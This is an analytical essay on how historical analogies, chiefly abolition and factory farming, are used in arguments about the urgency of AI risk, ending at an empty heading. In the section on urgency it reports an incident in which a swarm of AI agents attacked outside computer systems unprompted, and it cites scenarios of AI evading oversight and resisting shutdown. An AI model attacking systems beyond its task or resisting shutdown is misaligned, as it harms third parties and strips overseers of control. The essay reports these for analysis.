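# Historical analogies in arguments about the urgency of AI risk

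## How an argument from history to AI risk works

Arguments from history to AI risk compare AI today with a past episode and draw a lesson about how fast people should act. People who want faster action most often cite slavery and its abolition, factory farming, the atomic bomb and the first weeks of Covid. Their opponents cite predicted disasters that never happened and technologies that frightened people and then became ordinary.

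*AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026), a newspaper column from December 2026, is typical of the genre. It compares a plea by AI executives for limits on their own industry to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons could end the human species. It also cites the founding of the United Nations and *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which helped to launch the environmental movement. Dobie concedes one difference, that people who create a threat rarely ask others to stop them, and concludes that the public would be wise to listen. He never explains why the earlier warnings deserved a hearing or whether the same reason holds for AI, and answering those questions is most of the difficulty in such arguments.

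### AI risk and the people who argue about it

In these arguments, AI risk means the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though people also use the phrase for lesser harms such as fraud or lost jobs. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) reviewed the evidence with more than 100 experts in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named a member of the report's advisory panel. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, people could lose control if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree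 widely about how likely that is.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most. Global health, animal welfare and AI risk are among its main causes. To choose between such different causes, members ask how many beings each problem affects, how badly, and how much difference further effort would make. People with this habit readily make comparisons across centuries, and someone who campaigns against battery cages already has an example of a harm that most people overlook.

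The AI safety movement overlaps with EA but is broader, and includes academic researchers, campaigners, officials and many employees of the companies that build the most capable systems. Its members disagree about remedies. Some have called for a pause in development since a 2023 open letter, while others want to keep building under stricter conditions. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. According to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other AI leaders supported the idea of pacing.

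The heads of the companies went further that autumn. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for legislation. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

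VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new statutes and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They also reported that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, responded to Amodei's plan by calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. Amodei backed a slowdown, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

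### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy runs from a source case, which people already know about, to a target case, which they want to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a standard form: the two cases are alike in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target has that feature too, or one like it. For arguments from history it helps to spell out one more line:

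1. The source case had feature B.
2. In the source case, B went with outcome C.
3. The target case also has B.
4. So we should expect C in the target case.

The second line needs the most scrutiny, because "went with" can describe anything from a cause to a coincidence. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that other planets had life, because like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but Reid had no grounds for thinking that an orbit, a rotation or a moon had produced life on Earth. Without such grounds, more similarities of the same kind would have added very little support to his argument.

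A single similarity can support an analogy better than Reid's whole list. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine had shown that effect before. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The guess was good because the same action in the body could plausibly cause both the curved tail and the pain relief. So B need not cause C directly, but the two must be connected in some way.

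The philosopher Mary Hesse called a likeness between the cases a *horizontal* relation and a connection between features within one case a *vertical* relation. Reid's argument had many horizontal relations but almost no vertical ones.

A historical argument might be that respectable people once dismissed the abolitionists, who were right, and some respectable people now dismiss those who warn about AI, so they are probably right too. Here B is being dismissed and C is being right. Both groups share B, but the abolitionists were right because of what slavery did to enslaved people, not because they were dismissed. The argument includes no corresponding fact about AI, so repairing it requires a different B.

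Many arguments from history conclude with a duty instead of a forecast. The features of the historical case are then meant to justify the conclusion, not to cause an outcome, and the closest model is how courts extend a precedent. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The decisions depended on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have checked for it, even though a crane looks more like a lift than a bottle does. A moral comparison between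 AI and slavery, or between AI and factory farming, needs such a principle, stated clearly enough that someone could show it does not apply.

### Five claims of urgency

To call AI risk urgent is to make five separate claims:

- The harm is large. For AI risk in the strict sense this means extinction or permanent loss of control, though many warnings concern smaller disasters.
- The harm is likely enough. How likely is enough depends on the size of the harm, since people insure against a fire that will probably never happen. A common yardstick is expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability.
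- The harm is soon, or at least the last good moment to act against it is.
- Acting now can prevent it.
- It is ours to prevent, where "we" may be a company, a government or whoever is listening to the argument.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that harm is very large and close to certain, but nobody calls it urgent because it is so far off. A vast volcanic eruption might happen soon and still be impossible to stop.

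Amodei's essays show how differently people have to argue for each claim. On likelihood, Amodei (2026) said in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January that he was not certain, that the risks might not materialise, and that much stronger government action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited two developments as such evidence. The first was the speed of progress since roughly the summer, as AI took a growing part in building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over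 the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a claim that a large harm could happen soon, although the harm is well short of extinction.

Amodei's case for "preventable" is separate from his case about speed, and a reader could accept either one without the other. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

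Historical comparisons rarely support more than one or two of the five. The comparison with Covid is mostly about timing. Infections that double every few days look trivial until shortly before they overwhelm hospitals, so a government that waits for visible harm acts too late. If AI capabilities grow in a similar way, the comparison supports "soon" and perhaps "preventable by acting now". It gives no reason to think that advanced AI would be dangerous, whereas doctors had already seen the virus kill people by early 2020. The comparison with slavery is mainly relevant to "ours to prevent", because it raises the question of what people owe to others when a harmful practice is profitable and normal. It doesn't support "likely enough", because nobody needed a forecast to know that slavery was doing harm.

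A speaker can use several comparisons, one for each claim. But three vivid episodes that all support only "large" give no support to the other four claims.

### Explaining, persuading and proving

How much an argument relies on a comparison also depends on the speaker's purpose. Amodei likens safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He uses the comparison only to explain that the early models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them. He also gives his reasons in plain terms, so his argument does not depend on the comparison.

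Persuading someone to take an idea seriously requires more. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, along with other things then known about living beings, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". That was enough to justify checking whether the hypothesis could explain a large number of facts, though some scholars reject this reading of Darwin's reasoning. An analogy of this kind shows that an idea is worth examining. A comparison between the Russell–Einstein manifesto and the AI leaders' plea might do the same by showing that people close to a technology have given serious warnings before, but the new warning would still need to be examined.

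An analogy rarely proves its conclusion. It can support precise predictions when equations of the same form govern both cases, which is why engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. No past episode is related to AI in this way, but history can sometimes provide more modest evidence by showing that something is possible. For example, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and points to banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. This precedent is good evidence that such an arrangement can exist, but weaker evidence that the evaluators would catch a dangerous AI system.

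John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to an analogy's conclusion. Even on that generous view, it may add very little, and an analogy that people stop checking can mislead them for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for the patterns this would produce. The correct explanation, which came later from quantum mechanics, was entirely different.

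### Abolition and factory farming: the basic facts

Slavery is one of the two historical cases that come up most often in the moral arguments. The dates matter because "abolition" can mean the end of the slave trade or the end of slavery itself, which happened decades apart.

| | Slave trade | Slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Act of 1807, in force 1808 | Act of 28 August 1833; forced "apprenticeship" ended 1 August 1838 |
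| United States | Act of 1807, imports unlawful from 1 January 1808 | Thirteenth Amendment, ratified 6 December 1865 |

William Wilberforce first moved for abolition of the slave trade in Parliament in 1789. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) recounts that when Britain's ban on the trade came into force, an estimated 700,000 Africans were still in slavery in the British West Indies, and that the campaigners had deliberately left slavery itself alone as a tactic. From 1823 their successors sought gradual emancipation, and in 1831 a younger group formed the Agency Committee to demand immediate emancipation. Writers on AI and on animals have kept this contrast, usually calling someone who wants to end an institution outright an *abolitionist* and someone who wants to reduce or reform it by steps a *gradualist*. The 1833 law was a compromise that freed children under six but forced adults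 to go on working unpaid for their former owners. It granted the owners £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

The U.S. Congress' *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves (1807)* banned the import of enslaved people but left slavery within the country in place. As the National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution* explains, President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 did not end slavery nationwide because it covered only areas in rebellion, not the slave states that had stayed in the Union. The Thirteenth Amendment, which Congress passed on 31 January 1865 and the states ratified that December, abolished slavery but allowed forced labour as punishment for a crime. Historians still dispute why slavery ended when it did.

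Factory farming has no agreed definition. In ordinary use, a factory farm raises many animals "in cramped spaces" (Species Unite, *99% of Farmed Animals in the US Are Factory-Farmed, Data Shows*) with little or no access to the outside. Legal categories can be narrower. The Sentience Institute, a research group, notes that a US farm with 37,500 chickens officially counts as a "concentrated animal feeding operation" only if it also meets certain conditions on water pollution.

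The standard count of slaughtered animals comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) put world meat production at 374 million tonnes in 2024. Using FAO data, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) counted 87,896,729,120 land animals slaughtered that year, about 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Chickens make up by far the largest share, and ducks, at 4.2 billion, outnumber pigs, sheep and cows combined. The total excludes fish, which the FAO records by weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* estimates that including them would more than double it.

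Not all of these animals came from factory farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* gives three-quarters as a reasonable estimate of the share of the world's farmed land animals living on factory farms at any given time. The share of slaughtered animals that came from factory farms could be different, because chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks.

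## The question of whether you would have been an abolitionist

Elmore (2025) imagined how members of the effective altruism movement might have discussed slavery online in 1858, three years before the American Civil War. The post, *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 24 December 2025. Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most capable AI.

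In the dialogue, an abolitionist asks a forum member to oppose an uncle who owns slaves. The forum member takes this as an attack on the whole family. The abolitionist says the forum member could tell the uncle he is wrong, stay out of his business and join the movement. But the forum member trained to run a plantation, can't see how to have that career among abolitionists, and finally refuses to help because the abolitionist was unpleasant.

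AI never comes up in the dialogue, but Elmore's replies to comments show that she had in mind people who say that AI could be catastrophic yet "want to work with the system on AI Safety". The uncle stands for a friend at an AI company, and the plantation job stands for a career there.

Forum users voted the post down to a score of –23. The most popular reply, at +48, came from Jesse Gainsburg, who objected that the harms of slavery were far more tangible than those of AI. Elmore was accusing many of the voters, so the score is a poor guide to whether she was right.

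### The argument behind the dialogue

Elmore wrote a satire and left her readers to work out the argument. One way to set it out is this:

1. In 1858, people who thought slavery a grave wrong had a duty to oppose it openly and to refuse to work for it, even at the cost of a career or of peace in the family.
2. They had this duty because slaveholders relied on the labour, money and good opinion of the people around them.
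3. You believe that AI companies are running a serious risk of killing everyone or of taking control away from humanity for good.
4. Running such a risk is a wrong of at least comparable gravity.
5. AI companies also rely on the labour, money and good opinion of the people around them.
6. So you have a duty to oppose the companies openly and to refuse to work for them.

The "you" in the third line is a reader who already thinks AI risk is serious. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can consistently reject that line, and the conclusion with it. The comparison gives such a person no reason to worry, because it doesn't concern how AI systems behave. John Locke called this kind of reasoning *ad hominem*, meaning that it presses people with the consequences of their own principles. Like other comparisons with slavery, it bears on "ours to prevent" and takes "large" and "likely enough" from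 what the reader already believes. Elmore seems to have understood this, since she answered Gainsburg that the people she was criticising generally do think AI risk is that important, "Or at least they say that."

Her title also makes a claim about character, that most EAs would have failed in this duty in 1858, since most fail in it now. That inference works only if a job at an AI company is relevantly like a job on a plantation, which is the point in dispute. Readers who think the two are different can't infer from the title what they would have done then.

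### What "abolitionist" means

Elmore defended her title by pointing to how many EAs are not vegetarian and do not donate to animal charities. Eric Neyman replied that her standard was too strict. He argued that an abolitionist, in ordinary usage, was someone who opposed slavery and would, for example, have voted to end it. The modern counterpart is someone who would vote to outlaw factory farms, and the vast majority of EAs oppose factory farming. Giving up meat is more like refusing to buy goods made by enslaved people, which very few people did.

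Ben West thought Elmore's forum member already sounded like a kind of abolitionist, and gave the example of the New York Manumission Society. More than half of its members, including John Jay, owned slaves, mostly a few domestic servants in each household. A committee proposed, unsuccessfully, that members free slaves under 28 when they reached 35, those between 28 and 38 after seven years, and those over 45 at once.

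Elmore answered that manumission, an owner's voluntary release of a slave, isn't abolition. She compared it to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, because in both cases the guilty parties decide how much to give up. West pointed out that the society's mandate was to promote gradual emancipation, but agreed that the forum member was not a "radical" abolitionist. Elmore said this difference in goals was her point. She wrote that people may admit they wouldn't have been radicals, but most modern people think they would have been.

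The society's history partly supports each of them. Its members would not commit to a timetable for freeing their own slaves, as Elmore would expect of any scheme that depends on the goodwill of people who profit. But in 1799 Jay, by then governor of New York, signed a gradual emancipation law that owners had to obey. So someone who fails Elmore's test in their own life may still help pass the kind of compulsory rule she wants. The leaders of AI companies who signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, and Amodei, who has since proposed legislation, may help bring in binding rules as Jay did, or may do no more than his fellow members.

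Much of the disagreement disappears once the different standards are side by side.

| What an abolitionist does | In 1858 | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the institution | Would vote to end slavery | Would vote to stop companies building superintelligence |
| Refuses to take part in it | Avoids slave-made goods and plantation jobs | Avoids AI products and jobs at AI companies |
| Works to end it by steps | Supports gradual emancipation laws | Supports binding limits that tighten over time |
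| Campaigns to end it at once | Joins the abolitionist movement | Campaigns in public for a pause |

Many EAs meet Neyman's standard (the first row) on AI as well as on slavery. In a survey of EA Forum users, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. Elmore's complaint is about the second and fourth rows, where opposition requires personal sacrifice.

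### How well people judge their own courage

Robert P. George, a legal scholar at Princeton, was asking students a version of the question years earlier. In July 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he sometimes asks them what position they would have taken on slavery if they had been white and living in the South before abolition. In the thread, which the blog Never Yet Melted copied, he reported their answer: "They all would have been abolitionists!" George says he will believe them if they can show that they have stood up for unpopular victims of injustice today, knowing that they might lose valuable professional opportunities, among other things.

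His test measures what people will sacrifice for a belief, but people can make sacrifices for false beliefs too. One reader of the blog assumed that opposing abortion would satisfy George, but a campaigner for abortion rights in a hostile town could meet the same conditions. In the AI debate, an activist who gives up a career to demand a pause would pass, and so would a researcher whose career ends because he insists that the danger is imaginary.

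The sacrifice matters because modern opponents of slavery have never had to make it. First Things' *Slavery and Grace* (2012) quotes the historian Jay Case, who points out that people today did not reach their view of slavery by wrestling with hard ethical and economic questions. They grew up without legal slavery, and nobody has told them that they would lose much of their wealth if society decided it was wrong. Elmore gives her forum member the ties that Case says people today lack.

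The general public is less confident than George's students. In YouGov's *Historical Figures and the Civil War* (2026), a poll of 1,066 American adults, 55% thought they would have supported the North in the Civil War, 10% the South, and 25% were not sure. Among people who live in the South, 46% chose the North and 15% the South. A Princeton classroom is an unusual sample, since 72% of people with a college degree chose the North, compared with 45% of those without one. The 2023 results in YouGov's *What do Americans think about Civil War* were similar, with 51% choosing the North and 12% the South. Supporting the North was also a much weaker commitment than abolitionism, since some slave states stayed in the Union. These polls give only limited support to Elmore's belief that most modern people see themselves as radical abolitionists.

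People can give much braver answers when the question is about the Holocaust. The Jewish news agency JTA reported on a poll of 1,000 Americans, commissioned by the distributors of a Holocaust film, in which two-thirds said they would have risked prison and death, for themselves and their families, to hide Jews during the Second World War.

Nobody can check those answers, but researchers at VU University in Amsterdam compared predictions with behavior in a smaller case. An experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a sensory deprivation study in which earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. He asked them to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects. They could refuse, and could also report him anonymously to an ethics committee. Of the 149, 76.5% wrote the message without reporting him, 14.1% refused, and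 9.4% reported him. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, only 3.6% predicted that they would comply and 64.5% that they would report him. They were a little more realistic about others, since 18.8% thought that an average student at their university would comply.

*The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reports that people overrate themselves more on moral traits such as honesty than on other desirable traits such as competence. A Macmillan Learning blog on teaching psychology connected George's question to experiments in which people predict that they would act more courageously than others actually do.

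The experiment makes Elmore's title plausible as a guess about most people, EAs included, although a 40-minute session in a Dutch laboratory is very different from life in a slave society. It gives less support to the challenge that she and George make. Personality tests did not distinguish the students who complied from the 35 who refused or reported the experimenter, though with so few in the second group the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. If situations matter more than character, how bravely someone behaves over AI is weak evidence of how they would have behaved over slavery.

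### The EA community in 1776

Thomas Kwa, writing for other effective altruists (EAs), asked about results rather than courage. Kwa imagined moving the EA community to Britain and the United States in 1776 and asked how much sooner slavery would have ended. In this thought experiment, EAs keep their present share of the population, wealth and political power but forget everything that happened after 1776. They also divide their attention between slavery and other major problems of the day, such as infectious disease and crop yields.

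Kwa guessed that EAs would have found some approaches the Quakers missed. The Quakers, a Protestant group that did much of the early campaigning, were more numerous than EAs are now and, in Kwa's view, more dedicated to abolition than EAs are to helping animals. But EAs might have recruited more actively, or been more willing to buy out American slaveholders, as Britain later bought out its own. They might even have prevented the US Constitution from including the clause that required the return of people who escaped slavery.

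A sceptic replied that the effect would have been small. People could see that enslaved people suffered without calculating anything. The argument that changed minds was mainly religious, and held that the enslaved were people whose needs deserved attention. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham was already making the utilitarian case. The most compelling practical arguments, such as the prospect of a massive civil war, required knowledge of the future that Kwa's EAs would have lacked. The sceptic thought they would have agreed almost unanimously that slavery was bad, but spent most of their time and money on disease and farming, where progress looked easier.

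Kwa answered that EAs have helped animals mostly by pressuring companies, not by spreading philosophical arguments, and that in AI policy an alliance with national security experts had produced real results. The sceptic doubted that this would carry over to abolition, because the abolitionists were already skilled at boycotts, pamphlets and lawsuits, and vested interests in Parliament had delayed them in Britain. Another respondent calculated that if there are 10,000 EAs among 8 billion people today, the same proportion in 1776 would give about 1,000 worldwide and three in the United States. Kwa had imagined that over half would be British or American, as now, but even that means only several hundred people. Another added that EAs' wariness of activism and politics would have hurt them, since British abolition needed both.

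The sceptic thinks EAs would have neglected slavery because of how they choose causes, not because they were timid. EAs favour problems where extra effort has a clear benefit, and abolition did not look like one in 1776. That worry applies less to AI, which many EAs already rank among the most important problems. The remark about activism is closer to Elmore's complaint, because it concerns what people do after choosing a cause.

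### Working inside an AI company

Elmore's forum member makes excuses for staying on the plantation. People who join AI companies to make AI safer have better arguments, and Joe Carlsmith has published one of the fullest statements of them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was leaving a grantmaking organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, including the document that specifies how it should behave.

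He fully accepts the third line of Elmore's argument. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try with current knowledge.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for going anyway:

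- AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as safety research on the newest models and providing credible evidence of danger. He thinks that in Anthropic's case this outweighs the harm it does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.
- An employee can do good even at a company that does harm overall. Carlsmith grants that employees usually add force to whatever their employer is already doing, but someone who works on safety may be pushing in another direction.
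- A pause would buy time, and somebody has to use the time to learn how to make AI systems safe.
- If Anthropic shut down alone, some of its rivals would carry on regardless.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers organisation that grew out of EA, lists similar advantages: stronger models, more computing power, and direct access to the people whose policies a safety researcher wants to improve. It also concludes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and it advises against most work that mainly has this effect. The guide rejects the common defence that someone else would take the job. Companies try to hire the best candidate, so the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, and therefore do more harm if the work is harmful.

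The plantation comparison fails because the two wrongs differ in kind. Slaveholders wronged people by holding them as property, and neither a kind overseer nor any amount of research could have changed that. The AI companies are accused of taking a terrible risk, which research might reduce. In Shapira's interview with her, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore herself allowed that there might one day be a way to build superintelligence that benefits people. If so, somebody has to find it, and some of the necessary experiments may need the most advanced models. Abolitionists had no comparable reason to work on plantations.

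Leaving also has different effects in the two cases. An owner who freed the people on one plantation helped them enormously even if no other owner did the same, whereas an AI company that closes while its rivals continue may leave everyone in almost as much danger as before.

A closer counterpart to the safety researcher might be the surgeon on a slave ship, who kept the voyage profitable by keeping captives alive. After leaving the trade, one such surgeon, Alexander Falconbridge, published an account of it in 1788 that helped the abolitionists. He could describe conditions on board because he had worked there.

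The plantation comparison is stronger for most other jobs at AI companies. An engineer who makes the technology more powerful while believing that it may well kill everyone cannot justify the job as safety research. The remaining justification is usually that the race will go on anyway. The historian Christopher Brown describes something similar in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. He says that anyone who reflected on slavery could see that it was wrong, but would also see "that's how the world works". Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it, and warns that people can easily abuse this justification.

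The comparison is also a reminder of how money affects judgement. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay, and the prospect of more for staying, can keep people in jobs they think they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in a company whose models he might have to judge unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could easily leave and bear a fall in the shares' value, but acknowledged that some distortion was possible.

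Staff at several companies can also justify their work in the same way. A person may reasonably think that the world is safer if the most responsible company leads, but *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that not every company can be the most responsible. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Carlsmith's post, found it incredible that it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic yet reached the opposite conclusion.

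Carlsmith and Elmore also disagree about the practical question of whether people inside AI companies make a pause more likely. Carlsmith expects they can, because companies are well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, though he is wary of plans that need Anthropic to act at great cost to its business. The July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked for ways to slow AI is some evidence for his view, since a request from the people building the technology is hard to dismiss as ignorance. The letter has not yet led to a law, which would settle the matter in his favour. Elmore distrusts anyone who will not stop what she calls "the speeding train with no brakes" before discussing where it should go. She also objects that safety researchers now either work for the companies or need their permission to study the models, and she thinks only outside regulation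 can make that research accountable.

### Calls for moral stigma

Elmore applies her conclusion to individuals. She called Carlsmith a "sellout" and told Shapira that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. She has said she will not be friends with anyone who works for an AI lab, though anyone who wants to expose wrongdoing or needs help leaving can still contact her.

Some campaigners go further and want the public to shame and ostracise AI company staff as evil people. They argue that parents who learned a neighbour was endangering their children would denounce him, so people who warn that AI could kill everyone's children and then socialise with its builders do not seem to believe their own warning. They also say that a decade of friendly conversation between safety advocates and AI developers has failed, and that developers ignore their doubts because they earn hundreds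 of thousands or millions of dollars. They would forgive staff who left, spoke publicly about what they had seen, and joined the opposition.

Others who share the fear object to calling people evil, though many of them are willing to call the work evil. They say that calling someone evil closes off conversation and makes gradual changes of mind harder, and that doing so wrongly causes serious harm that an apology won't repair. They also argue that many people who take part in something terrible would have behaved decently in another job. The Amsterdam experiment gives this last point some support, since the students who complied were not measurably worse people than the rest.

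An alignment researcher at OpenAI responded that such attacks gave him no wish to engage with the people making them, and argued that radicals often delay the causes they support, even when later generations decide they were right. He found comparisons with Adolf Eichmann abhorrent, partly because Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, had real victims, while AI's are so far hypothetical. Campaigners who make the comparison reply that they mean careerism without moral reflection, which Hannah Arendt described in her account of Eichmann's trial. Historians have since challenged her portrait of him as an unthinking functionary and concluded that he was a committed Nazi, so he is a poor example of such careerism.

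Neither side has much evidence about what stigma would do to the AI industry. It might deter recruits, or drive away the employees most likely to object from within. The second outcome is a real possibility because the complicity argument applies most strongly to people who take the danger seriously. A safety researcher who admits to a 10% chance of extinction is easier to accuse of acting against their own beliefs than an engineer who has never thought about the question. Elmore would probably accept the loss of the safety researchers. She told Shapira that those at Anthropic are trying to reach the next era safely and are not asking who should control it.

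## The objection that AI harm is neither tangible nor certain

Jesse Gainsburg, who wrote the most popular reply to Elmore's post about abolitionists, accepted comparisons between modern causes and the fight against slavery. Gainsburg focuses more on animal welfare than on AI, and has openly compared abolishing slavery with abolishing factory farming. But Gainsburg wrote that slavery and factory farming have already caused suffering, whereas a catastrophe from AI may never come. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about how much AI safety matters and about *p(doom)*, common shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

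The objection combines four complaints:

- The harm has not happened.
- Nobody can see it.
- People dispute how likely it is.
- Nobody can say who the victims will be.

A danger can have some of these features without the others. A dam above a town may never have failed, but engineers can measure its cracks and the council knows who lives downstream.

### Harm that has not happened

Preventing a harm means acting before it happens. Governments inspect dams that have never failed, and the physicist Leo Szilárd worried about atomic bombs years before anyone built one. Waiting for the harm to happen first makes no sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the evidence.

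Gainsburg's own examples also include much future suffering. Britain's Act of 1807 banned the slave trade but not slavery, so it protected Africans whom traders would otherwise have captured in later years. Because chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, a ban on factory farms that took effect next year would mostly help birds that have not yet hatched.

The campaigners of 1807 could be confident that ships would go on carrying captives, because ships had done so for centuries. In the same way, an insurer can price a fire policy because many houses have burned down. No such record exists for superintelligence, which makes AI risk harder to estimate but doesn't make the outcome any less bad.

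A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' worry that speculation about the future crowds out discussion of discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments are weak evidence about legislators or funders, who have to divide limited time and money between the two.

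### Harm that nobody can see

Most British people in the 1780s had never seen the inside of a slave ship. In 1788 abolitionists began circulating a diagram of one, the *Brookes*, with its captives packed side by side, and it became their best-known image. The ships had been just as crowded before the diagram appeared. Similarly, few people who eat chicken have been inside the sheds where the birds are raised, and nobody can see or smell radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer.

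In all these cases, people could check for the danger directly, by looking or by using a detector, but nobody can inspect a future catastrophe. The nearest substitute is to observe how present AI systems behave and ask whether the same behaviour would be dangerous in more capable ones. This evidence is indirect, and until 2026 most of it came from laboratory tests.

### Victims nobody can name

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a particular six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but that few will pay to stop hospitals from running down, although people would die from that too. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In the best-known experiment, which Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old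 girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

Small and Loewenstein had found earlier that people give more to help a particular victim even when they don't know the victim's name or face. People gave more to house a needy family if they read that the charity had already chosen the family than if they read that it would choose one later, although they learned nothing about the family in either case. The future victims of AI, like the family still to be chosen, are not yet determined.

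Later research has made the effect look much weaker. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no sign of the effect. So the lack of identifiable victims may explain little of the public's response to AI risk.

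Elmore doubted that tangible harm motivates people much, since many EAs eat meat although the animals are suffering now. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that EAs would have been better abolitionists because slavery was tangible, but it doesn't address Gainsburg's point that reasonable people can disagree about AI. Elmore may also be too pessimistic. If Neyman was right about EAs' opposition to factory farming, the animals' tangible suffering has convinced even EAs who still eat meat that the practice is wrong.

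Some philosophers think it *should* matter that a victim is identifiable when this shows that a risk is concentrated. A person who will certainly die without help seems to have a stronger claim to it than any one of a million people who each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, even though the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. But extinction would kill everyone together, so its risk isn't thinly spread. If its probability is 10%, each person's own chance of dying from it is 10%. The victims would also be unusually easy to identify, since they would be everyone alive at the time, though it is uncertain whether there will be any.

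### How likely the experts think it is

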